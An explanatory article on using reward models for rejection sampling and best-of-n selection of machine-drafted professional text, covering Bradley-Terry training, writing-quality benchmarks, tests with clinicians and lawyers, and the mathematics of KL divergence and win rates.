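# Rejection sampling and reward models as quality filters for generated professional text

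## How drafts are generated, scored and selected

Rejection sampling, in work on language models, means having a model write several drafts of the same text, scoring each one automatically and keeping only those that score well. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two texts people would prefer. Developers use the method to improve the answers users see and to prepare text for training later models. The method developed in research on summaries and question answering. The same procedure works on professional text, meaning the reports, letters, clinical answers and legal analysis that people write as part of skilled work and judge by the standards of that work. Most of the method's difficulties arise because no automatic check can settle whether such writing is good.

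Suppose an accountant has to tell a client that a late filing has led to a penalty, and that the client can appeal but will probably lose. The accountant types the facts into a drafting tool. The tool's language model, called the generator, writes eight letters, called candidates, from the same prompt. One opens with the penalty, another opens with two sentences of sympathy, one gives the deadline for an appeal, and one overstates the client's chances. The reward model takes the prompt together with each letter and returns one number per letter, such as 1.9, 1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6. The tool shows the accountant the letter that scored 1.9, the accountant sends it, and the software deletes the other seven unread. If only the letter that scored 1.4 gave the appeal deadline, the client receives a letter without it, and neither she nor the accountant will know that another draft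 included it.

This is best-of-n sampling with n = 8. The score is a proxy for true quality, which here means what a qualified accountant would think of the letter after reading it carefully.

### Why the drafts differ

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities that take the added token into account. The eight letters differ because each came from a different series of random draws. An early draw can greatly affect the rest of a letter, since opening with "Unfortunately" shifts the probabilities of everything after it.

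A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the eight letters come out practically identical and selecting among them serves no purpose.

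Sampling at a higher temperature gives the filter more varied drafts, but also more bad ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sampled at 0.7 when they wanted a batch of summaries to select from, and at zero when they wanted a single summary from each model, because zero did better in their tests. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, chose 0.8 for long answers to questions after tuning the setting with human evaluations. Neither value is necessarily right for letters or reports. At any temperature, the filter can only select from the drafts the generator wrote, so if none of the eight letters gives the appeal deadline, the selected letter won't either.

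### Why prose needs a learned score

A program can check each candidate piece of code by running tests, and each arithmetic answer by comparing it to a known one. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that this kind of selection works well but is unavailable in most real settings, where nobody has a correct answer to check against. In those settings, the standard practice is to select candidates using a learned proxy score.

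Cheaper substitutes do badly. ROUGE, for many years the usual automatic measure for summaries, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with the choices of paid human judges on short summaries of Reddit posts. When both summaries came from an ordinary model, ROUGE agreed with the judges about 57% of the time. When both came from a model improved with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. When the researchers used ROUGE as the score in a best-of-n filter, the quality of the chosen summaries peaked sooner, and at a lower level, than it did with a reward model. Word overlap stopped being informative once the summaries improved, which suggests it would be a poor filter for competent professional drafts.

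A reward model learns from people's choices instead. Nakano and colleagues scaled theirs so that the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring text. A one-point gap means a chance of about 73%. On that scale, a reader has a predicted 62% chance of preferring the accountant's winning letter, which scored 1.9, to the runner-up, which scored 1.4. The model therefore predicts that in more than a third of such comparisons the reader would prefer the draft that the software deleted.

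It is harder to decide whose preference the score should predict. Even the researchers in the summarisation project, who had written the criteria themselves, agreed with each other on only about 73% of pairs. Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical score exists when people supply only comparisons. For professional text, the sensible standard is the judgement of qualified readers, but two qualified readers can still differ a good deal.

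### Three procedures with one name

The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it has a different meaning. Statisticians use it to reproduce exactly a distribution that is hard to sample directly, by drawing from an easier one and discarding some of the draws at random. Suppose a generator writes formal letters 80% of the time and informal ones 20%, and someone wants an even mix. They can keep every informal letter and keep each formal one with a probability of one quarter, which leaves about twenty of each from a hundred drafts. In general, a draw is kept with probability q/(Mp), where p is its probability under the easy distribution, q is its probability under the wanted one, and M is a constant large enough that the result never exceeds one. This can waste many draws. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the acceptance rate can become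 very low for high-dimensional data. A page of text is high-dimensional.

Best-of-n ranks a batch of drafts and always returns exactly one, the top-ranked, however good or bad the batch is. Many authors call it rejection sampling, although it involves no random rejection. Nakano and colleagues list "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)" as a single method, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for best-of-n.

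*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how the statistician's method relates to best-of-n. Its target is the generator's own distribution, tilted towards high scores. From this it derives a rule that accepts a draft with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the draft's score, r_max is the highest score among the drafts not yet accepted, and β is a number the user sets. With β at 0.5, the value the paper mostly uses, the accountant's top letter is certain to pass, the runner-up passes 37% of the time, the letter at 0.9 about 14%, and the one at −0.6 less than 1%. A very large β lets every draft through and leaves the generator's behaviour unchanged. As β approaches zero, only the top draft survives, which is best-of-n. Liu and colleagues interpret β as a measure of trust in the reward model, with a small value suited to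 an accurate and robust model and a larger value to a less reliable one. On that reading, using best-of-n means trusting the ranking completely, though few people who use it have deliberately chosen to do so.

A threshold filter instead keeps every draft that scores above a fixed value, so one prompt may yield four drafts and another none. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on how developers train language models after their initial training, illustrates this with a small table of scores.

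| Prompt | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Best-of-four takes the highest-scoring draft from each row, including the one that scores 0.6 in the last row. Lambert compares this with taking the five highest scores in the whole table, which selects two drafts for prompt 3 and none for prompt 5. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the same five drafts. If prompt 5 were the only request for a letter refusing a claim, the filtered collection would contain no refusal letters, even though nobody chose to exclude them.

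A score threshold can mislead because it depends on the scores' actual values and compares them across prompts. Reward models typically learn from pairs of drafts written for the same prompt, so a 0.6 on one prompt doesn't necessarily indicate the same quality as a 0.6 on another. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores within one prompt, and doubling every score or adding ten to each wouldn't change which draft it selects. The low scores in the last row may reflect weak drafts, but they may equally reflect a kind of document that the reward model generally scores low.

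### Where the filter sits

The accountant's tool filters drafts at the moment of answering and leaves the generator unchanged. For every letter sent, it must generate and score n drafts. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer, often use related techniques. The computation required grows quickly when n is large. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed about 700 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips to write and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, even with a very small generator.

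A developer can instead filter drafts while building training data. The generator writes several drafts for each of many prompts, the reward model picks the best, and the developer trains the generator further on the winners. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on models that operate a web browser, describes it as a widely adopted strategy. Selection happens only during training, so each later answer needs just one draft. But training also builds the filter's effects, wanted or not, into the model. Lambert finds the method poorly documented for something so common, and suggests training a second copy on randomly picked drafts as an easy control. If the copy trained on high-scoring drafts does no better, the scores or the drafts are not supplying a useful signal.

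The filter can also clean a synthetic corpus, a large body of machine-written text meant for training. If the corpus has only one version of each document, there are no alternatives to rank, so a threshold is the natural tool. But a threshold can have little effect. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) analyses a corpus of written-out reasoning for predicting what a user will choose next, with five candidates for each user history. A pass/fail rule, which kept any candidate whose measured usefulness was above zero, rejected few and brought little improvement on its own. Most of the improvement came from picking the best of the five, which helped less on datasets where the five were close in usefulness. Recommendation data is very different from prose, but in either case a threshold that nearly every draft passes leaves the collection almost unchanged.

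### Early uses

Scoring candidates with a learned model predates today's language models. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, traced their approach to "learning to rank", the methods that search engines use to order results. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of short summaries, trained reward models on them, and used the scores mainly for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights to raise its average score. They presented best-of-n as a simple alternative that needs no training. Even in this early work, they sent some of the selected summaries back to the human judges and used the verdicts to train the next reward model.

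A year later, best-of-n was the main method in WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote paragraph-length answers, with references, to questions from a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations. Nakano and colleagues generated 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and kept the one a reward model scored highest. With the largest model, human judges preferred the best of 64 to an unselected answer 68% of the time, and to answers that people had written using the same browsing tool 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model produced answers that judges preferred to the unselected baseline only 58% of the time, and combining it with selection added little.

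Of this early work, WebGPT's sourced explanations are the closest to professional text, but the 68% figure needs careful interpretation. Each of the 64 attempts included its own browsing, so the filter was selecting research as well as writing, and Nakano and colleagues suggest this is one reason selection worked so well. They also found that their judges had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, so a preference for the selected answer is weaker evidence of its accuracy than of its appeal.

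### How far selection moves the text

Selection changes the probability that the system as a whole produces each possible text, known as its output distribution. The usual measure of this change is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, expressed in units called nats. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the texts the system produces after selection.

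Suppose a generator opens half its letters with the bad news and half with sympathy, and that 80% of the letters sent after filtering open with sympathy. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.6 for sympathy and 0.4 for bad news, and their natural logarithms are 0.47 and −0.92. Weighting these by the new probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats. The divergence would be zero if the filter changed nothing and 0.69 if it let through only sympathetic openings. Whole letters vary in far more ways than their openings, so the figures for real filters are larger. Stiennon and colleagues put the divergence at 1.2 nats for best-of-8, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.2 for best-of-512, so each eightfold increase in drafts adds about two nats.

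KL divergence measures how far the text has moved, but not in which direction. A filter that made 80% of letters open with the bad news would also give a divergence of 0.19. Gao and colleagues add that some changes to a model increase the divergence without improving either the proxy score or true quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with very little divergence. The proxy score shows that the selected letter did better, but not how. So whenever a filtered text scores higher, the value of the whole method depends on what else about the text has changed.

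An early reward model favored longer summaries more than human judges did. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether their larger reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edits made a summary shorter, human judges chose the improved version about three quarters of the time, and the reward model chose it roughly two thirds of the time. A filter using that model's scores would tend to select longer summaries than readers wanted, even as the scores rose.

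## How reward models are trained and how well they judge professional writing

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the final layer, which computes a probability for every possible next token, with one that converts the model's internal representation of a finished text into a single score. They then train the model on thousands of human comparisons so that its scores predict which text people would choose. These predictions tend to be most accurate for texts like those in the comparisons, which in most published datasets are chat answers and rarely letters, reports or legal opinions.

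### Learning a score from comparisons

The standard training method goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Their model gives each item a score and assumes that the two scores alone determine how often one item beats the other. In the form that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use for language models, the probability that a person prefers text 1 to text 2, when both answer the same prompt, is

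exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Take two of the accountant's eight letters, one with a score of 1.2 and one with −0.6. The exponentials are 3.32 and 0.55, so the predicted chance that a reader prefers the first letter is 3.32 divided by 3.87, or 86%.

During training, a person has already chosen between the two letters, and the software calculates a loss that measures how badly the scores predicted the choice. The loss is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the person chose the letter that scored 1.2, the loss is 0.15. If they chose the other, it is 1.95. The software then adjusts the model's weights to raise the chosen letter's score and lower the rejected one's. The strength of the adjustment is one minus the predicted probability of the choice, which is 0.14 in the first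 case and 0.86 in the second. Choices to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, so mislabeling an obvious pair does more damage than mislabeling a close one.

The formula also assumes that a single score per letter can capture readers' preferences. If readers prefer letter A to letter B 73% of the time and B to letter C 73% of the time, each gap is one point, so they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real readers may not be this consistent. A and B may differ mainly in tone, and A and C in how accurately they describe the appeal, and readers may care much more about one than the other. Training then produces scores that are a compromise between these comparisons.

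Annotators often disagree, so developers clean the comparisons before training on them. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared each pair of chat answers and said whether one was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers dropped 10% of the tasks because the judgements were too far apart, and the 22% of samples whose average preference was zero. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The remaining 7,118 pairs were fairly clear-cut. A filter choosing among eight drafts from one generator will often have to compare texts that are closer in quality than these, and a reward model trained this way is trained on few such comparisons.

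### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every refusal letter and subtracting five from every letter of thanks would not change those differences, so every predicted probability and the total loss would stay the same. If r(x, y) is the score of text y for prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits the data exactly as well, where c is any function of the prompt alone.

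The scores of two refusal letters, −3.1 and −3.6, therefore carry the same information as those of the accountant's top two, 1.9 and 1.4, yet a threshold of zero would discard both refusals. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so its offsets aren't completely arbitrary, but training doesn't correct them. The best Bradley–Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a single benchmark. Its developers consider such models suitable for ranking answers to one prompt, but not for filtering by a fixed score.

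### Ratings and written verdicts

A regression reward model learns from ratings instead. Annotators rate each text separately, for instance from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. A predicted 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt, so a threshold is reasonable as long as annotators used the scale in the same way for letters and for reports. But ratings are coarse and can miss differences between answers. When two answers in the HelpSteer2 data had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

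A generative reward model writes an assessment that ends with a score or a choice. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these models with "discriminative" ones, which output only a number. A generative model can follow instructions about what to look for, including a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for the task). It is also much slower. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues estimate that a scalar or regression model needs about as much computation as generating one token, while a written justification can take hundreds of tokens. If a generative model can only compare two texts at a time, finding the best of 64 drafts takes at least 63 comparisons.

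The same researchers trained all three types from one base model on the same prompts and answers. They tested them on RewardBench, an older benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. The regression model scored 93.0%, and a Bradley–Terry model that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7%. Starting the Bradley–Terry training from the regression model raised the score to 93.7%. The models that learned to write a justification scored 88.1% or lower. On these tasks, the choice between ratings and comparisons made little difference, as long as training used all the information the annotators had given.

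### Learning from editors' changes

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models using 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that language models had written and expert writers had edited. They treated each edited version as preferable to its original. Each version also had a quality score from 1 to 10, so they could train on both comparisons and ratings. Their best model, WQRM (Writing Quality Reward Model), used a fairly small network but outperformed versions based on a 70-billion-parameter language model.

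An editor who improves a paragraph usually leaves its subject alone, so the two versions differ mainly in the writing. This is an advantage for professional text, but it also limits what the model can learn. WQRM's input doesn't include the instruction behind a paragraph, so its score can't reflect that a letter about a penalty should have included the deadline for an appeal.

To test the model, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which contains 4,729 judgements of which of two texts is better. They also tested Skywork-8B, a general-purpose scalar reward model that scores 93% on RewardBench, and the language model GPT-4o, which they asked to pick the better text. Random guessing would score 50% in every row.

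| Dataset | Texts in each pair | Pairs | WQRM | Skywork | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | AI and human | 1,120 | 99.8% | 90.3% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | long stories, AI and human | 144 | 80.6% | 68.1% | 56.2% |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts and expert-edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | two human texts | 300 | 67.3% | 34.0% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | two AI texts, judged by the public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
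| Average of the five | | 4,729 | 74.3% | 60.5% | 40.9% |

The gap between Skywork's 93% and its 60.5% is good evidence that skill at judging chat answers doesn't carry over to judging prose. WQRM's 74.3% calls for more caution because it weights the five rows equally. Weighting every pair equally instead lowers it to about 70% and raises Skywork's to 63%. The first row, where the better text is always the human one, also raises the average considerably. Without that row, WQRM averages 68% and Skywork 53%. Even Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that wasn't designed to judge quality, scored 65.0% on the whole benchmark, more than Skywork.

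A best-of-n filter chooses only among machine-written drafts, so being able to recognise human prose doesn't help it. LM Arena is the only one of the five datasets made up entirely of machine-written pairs, and on it WQRM did no better than chance and no other model reached 60%. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest this is because the public's judgements are noisier than the experts' and cover a broader range of requests. A model trained on literary paragraphs may also fail on everyday chatbot requests, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

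### A selection test with professional writers

The researchers then used WQRM as a filter and had professional writers judge the results. They generated 100 first drafts from 90 instructions for literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. A second model wrote 20 edited versions of each draft, and WQRM scored them all. Nine writers, recruited through leading American creative-writing programmes, ranked sets of three texts: the first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. Three writers ranked each set.

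On average, where 1 is best, the best-scoring edit ranked 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. The best-scoring edit also ranked first in each of the three kinds of writing. The experts preferred the text that WQRM scored higher 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores were more than a point apart.

However, the researchers drew the random edit only after discarding every edit that scored below the first draft. The random edit's small lead over the first draft therefore combines the effects of editing and filtering, and the study has no comparison that would separate them. If the discarded edits were worse, the best edit's lead over one drawn at random from all the edits would have been larger than the figures suggest. All 20 candidates were also revisions of one draft, so the result shows less about choosing among independently written letters, which can differ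 in content and structure.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked how well a gap in WQRM scores predicts an expert's preference. When two texts were within half a point of each other, an individual expert had only a 55% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. When the gap was above three points, the chance was 80%. The Bradley–Terry formula would give 62% for a gap of half a point and 95% for a gap of three, but it doesn't apply to WQRM's scores, which are on a 10-point quality scale. Anyone using this kind of score has to measure how often experts prefer the higher-scoring text at a given gap.

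Applying the experts' changes one at a time raised the median score by about 0.2 points per change. The average passage had eight changes, so a full professional edit is worth roughly 1.6 points, and half a point corresponds to two or three small improvements. If the accountant's top two letters were half a point apart, the filter's choice between them would be nearly arbitrary, and the tool would do better to show her both.

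The study included marketing copy but no letters, reports or legal documents. Repeating it on those kinds of text would not be expensive, since the writers earned $100 for every ten sets they ranked, or about $3,000 in fees for all 300 rankings.

### When both drafts are competent

A strong generator rarely writes a letter with bad grammar or an obvious factual mistake, so a filter must often choose between acceptable drafts. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests this case with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic check first removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignored instructions. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed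 which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, barely above chance. The paper's abstract contrasts this with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs only. The three generative models average about 65% across both languages. The scalar average is also in doubt because two unrelated models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably due to a copying error.

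One of the eight genres, "functional documents", is close to workplace writing. It includes meeting minutes, cover letters, product manuals, proposals and academic abstracts, and a few less typical items such as eulogies. Averaging the published results for each type of judge gives the following.

| Type of judge | All genres, both languages | Functional documents, English | Functional documents, Chinese |
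|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models (4) | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| Generative reward models (3) | 65% | 72% | 60% |
| General language models asked to choose (14) | 54% | 62% | 46% |

On English functional documents, both the generative reward models and the general language models did somewhat better than overall. But the annotators' scale makes it hard to say what the better models were detecting. It reserves the top mark for creative, original work and gives a competent product manual as an example of the second-best level. A filter that followed these labels would reward flair in meeting minutes, where a manager would probably want none. Scalar models mostly fail the benchmark, but it tests only taste. It leaves out errors of fact and ignored instructions, which are among the first things a lawyer or an accountant would look for.

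### Choosing one text from several

In most of these tests, a model chooses between two texts. A filter has to find the best of many, which is harder because the best text must outscore every other one. If a model judged 80% of pairs correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would rank the best of four drafts first only 51% of the time. Mistakes tend to overlap, so real results are somewhat better. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both tasks in the helpfulness part of their benchmark, which uses real chatbot requests and labels from GPT-4. It chose correctly in 81.5% of pairs but identified the best of several answers only 63.9% of the time.

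A reward model that is good at picking the better of two replies isn't always good at picking the best of several. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on counselling dialogue based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The model with the highest accuracy on pairs, 86.5%, fell to 67.0% when it had to find the best of several replies. A general language model scored only 78.0% on pairs but 73.4% on the harder task, so choosing between the two by their accuracy on pairs would have given the worse filter.

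Model rankings on creative prose may also depend on whose judgement the benchmark represents. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 prompts with four stories each. The model must pick the preferred story, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, two Skywork models 31% and 33%, and WQRM 24.0%. On the Writing Quality benchmark the order was reversed, with WQRM far ahead of GPT-4o.

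Part of the reason may be that WQRM was trained on paragraphs of at most 400 words, while StoryRMB uses whole stories. The labels also differ. Expert writers made most of the judgements in the Writing Quality benchmark. For StoryRMB, four language models ranked the stories first and people checked the rankings, deciding for themselves only where the models strongly disagreed. Checkers may well accept a plausible ranking, which would favour judges that rank stories much as the four models do.

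Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs, many of them based on human-written stories. It scored 75.0% on StoryRMB. They then had it choose the best of 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Human annotators had ranked the stories independently of any model. In comparisons with five other reward models, StoryReward chose the higher-ranked story 68% to 75% of the time and the lower-ranked one 14% to 26% of the time. This is strong evidence that training on the right kind of text improves selection, but it doesn't show how much better the selected stories were than random ones, because the comparisons were only between reward models.

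### Whether a judge should reason first

The evidence on whether reasoning makes judges more accurate looks contradictory. The most accurate judge in *Beyond Correctness* wrote out its reasoning before choosing, but in *HelpSteer2-Preference* the same practice lowered accuracy. On the Writing Quality benchmark, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 51.7% and 46.0%.

The winner's advantage does not seem to come from general reasoning ability. *Beyond Correctness* also tested 14 general language models, and those that reason at length did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 got only 48.1% of the English pairs right, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no special reasoning training, got 68.7%. (All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better.) Reasoning models had an advantage only when trained specifically as judges, and not consistently even then. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B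 is the same size as the winner and also reasons before choosing, yet it scored 56.8% on the English pairs, 25 points lower. The starting model or the training must account for that difference. *Beyond Correctness* includes no scalar model trained on the winner's data, so it can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* includes a matched comparison, in which models trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0% and models trained to write the annotators' justifications as well scored 88.1%. But the latter learned by imitating free-form explanations for about 6,600 general chat tasks, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues warn that a different kind of dataset could lead to a different conclusion.

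Chakrabarty and colleagues found that explanations can help in training even if the finished judge never writes any. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write reasons for the experts' edits, using examples from two professional writers. Adding these reasons to the training data raised a 70-billion-parameter model's average on the Writing Quality benchmark from 57.6% to 70.2%. Having the model write its own reasons gave a smaller gain, to 67.3%. More than half of the larger gain came from the 144 pairs of long stories, so that gain may not be typical.

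A written explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. With only two options, a guess succeeds half the time, and a training method that rewards only correct verdicts also rewards lucky ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques of chat answers with critiques by people. The rate of correct verdicts with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small RM-R1 model. In one example, a model called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and chose the one with the better structure. The human critic chose the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

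The percentages are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the critiques, including its own, with the human ones, and a critique that differs from a person's isn't always wrong. Still, models gave more accurate verdicts when they were rewarded for agreeing with the human critiques as well as the verdicts. This suggests that reasoning helps a judge when its reasons are checked during training. An accountant therefore shouldn't treat a fluent explanation of why one letter won as proof that it was the better letter.

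### What a general benchmark predicts

Few users will run their own tests, so they need to know whether a published benchmark score predicts how well a reward model works as a filter. Malik and colleagues examined this with RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas, the model must pick the one good answer out of four. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

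RewardBench 2 compared 113 reward models' scores on its benchmark with how well they chose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation was 0.87, so the scores account for about three quarters of the variation in those results. The scores were a much weaker guide to how well the models worked in reinforcement learning.

Six of the seven tests have answers that a program can check. They cover school and competition mathematics, programming, reasoning puzzles, factual trivia and instructions with precise constraints. The seventh, AlpacaEval 2, uses open-ended chat requests and has a language model judge the answers. None of the seven tests covers letters, reports or other professional prose. The 0.87 is thus mainly evidence that reward models good at spotting wrong answers are also good at selecting right ones.

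A reward model that scores well on a benchmark can still judge prose poorly. One Skywork model scored 73.1% on RewardBench 2, where chance is about 25%, but only 53.1% on the English pairs of *Beyond Correctness*, where chance is 50%. A newer model from the same family, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, leads the published RewardBench 2 results with 84.1%. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested its ability to judge how well pieces of writing met the detailed requirements in their prompts. On the hardest of three measures, it scored 32.9, against 79.4 for human annotators. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task scored 78.0, and a general language model ten times larger scored 78.7 without special training.

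This is encouraging for professional text, which often has to meet a list of requirements. A firm could probably find or train a model to check that its letters state the penalty, the deadline and the chances of an appeal. This is a narrower task than judging which of two complete letters is better.

### Tests with lawyers and clinicians

Few published tests compare reward models with the judgement of practising professionals, and the most substantial are in medicine. In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 preference items based on answers from about 30 language models, but only 124 items concern legal writing. The rest test legal reasoning, using prompts rewritten so that each answer gives an analysis followed by a checkable conclusion.

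*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) introduces another benchmark with the same name, for legal answers based on retrieved documents. One language model labelled 2,400 answers, and three more labelled them again as a check. They agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its documents. Since 86% of answers were labelled "fully supported", labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree about three quarters of the time. Even close agreement among language models would not show that a lawyer would agree with them. Work has also begun on other fields, including *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026).

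In medicine, *CLR-voyance* (2026) compares how five models and pairs of clinicians judged answers about the care of hospital patients. In one comparison, on a group of obesity cases, the models agreed with the clinicians 72% to 80% of the time. These figures count only cases where both clinicians agreed, which are probably easier than the rest. *MedArena* (2026) collects the preferences of 305 clinicians and fits a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for style, which helps separate preferences for content from preferences for presentation. It is meant to rank language models, but developers could train a reward model on this kind of data.

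Expert preferences may be the wrong target for a reward model. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that clinicians' comparisons of medical answers are a poor proxy for clinical safety. It draws on 26,804 blind comparisons by at least 736 clinicians, who also rated answers separately for accuracy and harmlessness on a scale from −2 to +2. If the paper is right, a reward model that predicted clinicians' choices perfectly could still select an unsafe answer, so a medical filter would need a separate safety check.

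## The mathematics of choosing the best of n drafts

If no two drafts get the same score, the effect of best-of-n on the generator's output can be calculated exactly. This effect depends on how many drafts the filter compares and where each one ranks, but not on what the score measures. The same formulas therefore apply to a reward model whose scores agree with an experienced accountant's judgement and to one that mostly rewards length.

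### How selection changes a draft's probability

Take one letter that the generator writes with probability p, and let F be the share of the generator's letters that score lower. A letter in the middle of the ranking has F = 0.5, and one that outscores 90% of the others has F = 0.9. The chance that the first of n drafts is this letter and that the other n − 1 all score lower is p × F^(n−1). The letter could equally well be the second draft, or the third, and so on, so the filter selects it with probability

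n × F^(n−1) × p

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) starts from this formula. Selection multiplies each letter's probability by nF^(n−1). With the accountant's eight drafts, the multiplier is 0.06 for a letter in the middle of the ranking, 3.8 for one at F = 0.9 and almost 8 for one at the top. It equals 1 at F = 0.74, so selection makes letters in the top 26% of the ranking more common and the rest rarer.

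Choosing the best of n drafts can make a feature at most n times as common. If one letter in 1,000 gives the appeal deadline and n is 8, at most eight in 1,000 selected letters will give it, however highly the reward model scores letters that do. Improving the prompt could raise that rate far more than improving the reward model.

### Win rate and KL divergence

The simplest way to judge which letter wins is by the proxy score itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an intuitive way to find the resulting win rate. Suppose the tool writes n + 1 letters, sets one aside at random and selects the highest-scoring of the rest. Each letter is equally likely to have the highest score, so the one set aside scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1). Otherwise the selected letter beats it, so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

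KL divergence is the logarithm of the multiplier, averaged over the selected letters. The logarithm of nF^(n−1) is log n + (n − 1) log F, so only the average of log F is missing. An unselected letter is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, which means that its F is uniform between 0 and 1. The selected letter's F is the largest of n such numbers and has density nF^(n−1). Integrating log F against that density from 0 to 1 gives −1/n, so

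KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For eight drafts this is 2.08 − 0.88, or 1.20 nats, the figure that Stiennon and colleagues gave for best-of-8.

| Drafts (n) | Win rate on the proxy score | Gain in win rate from one more draft | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16.7 points | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.3 points | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.3 points | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.02 points | 3.17 |

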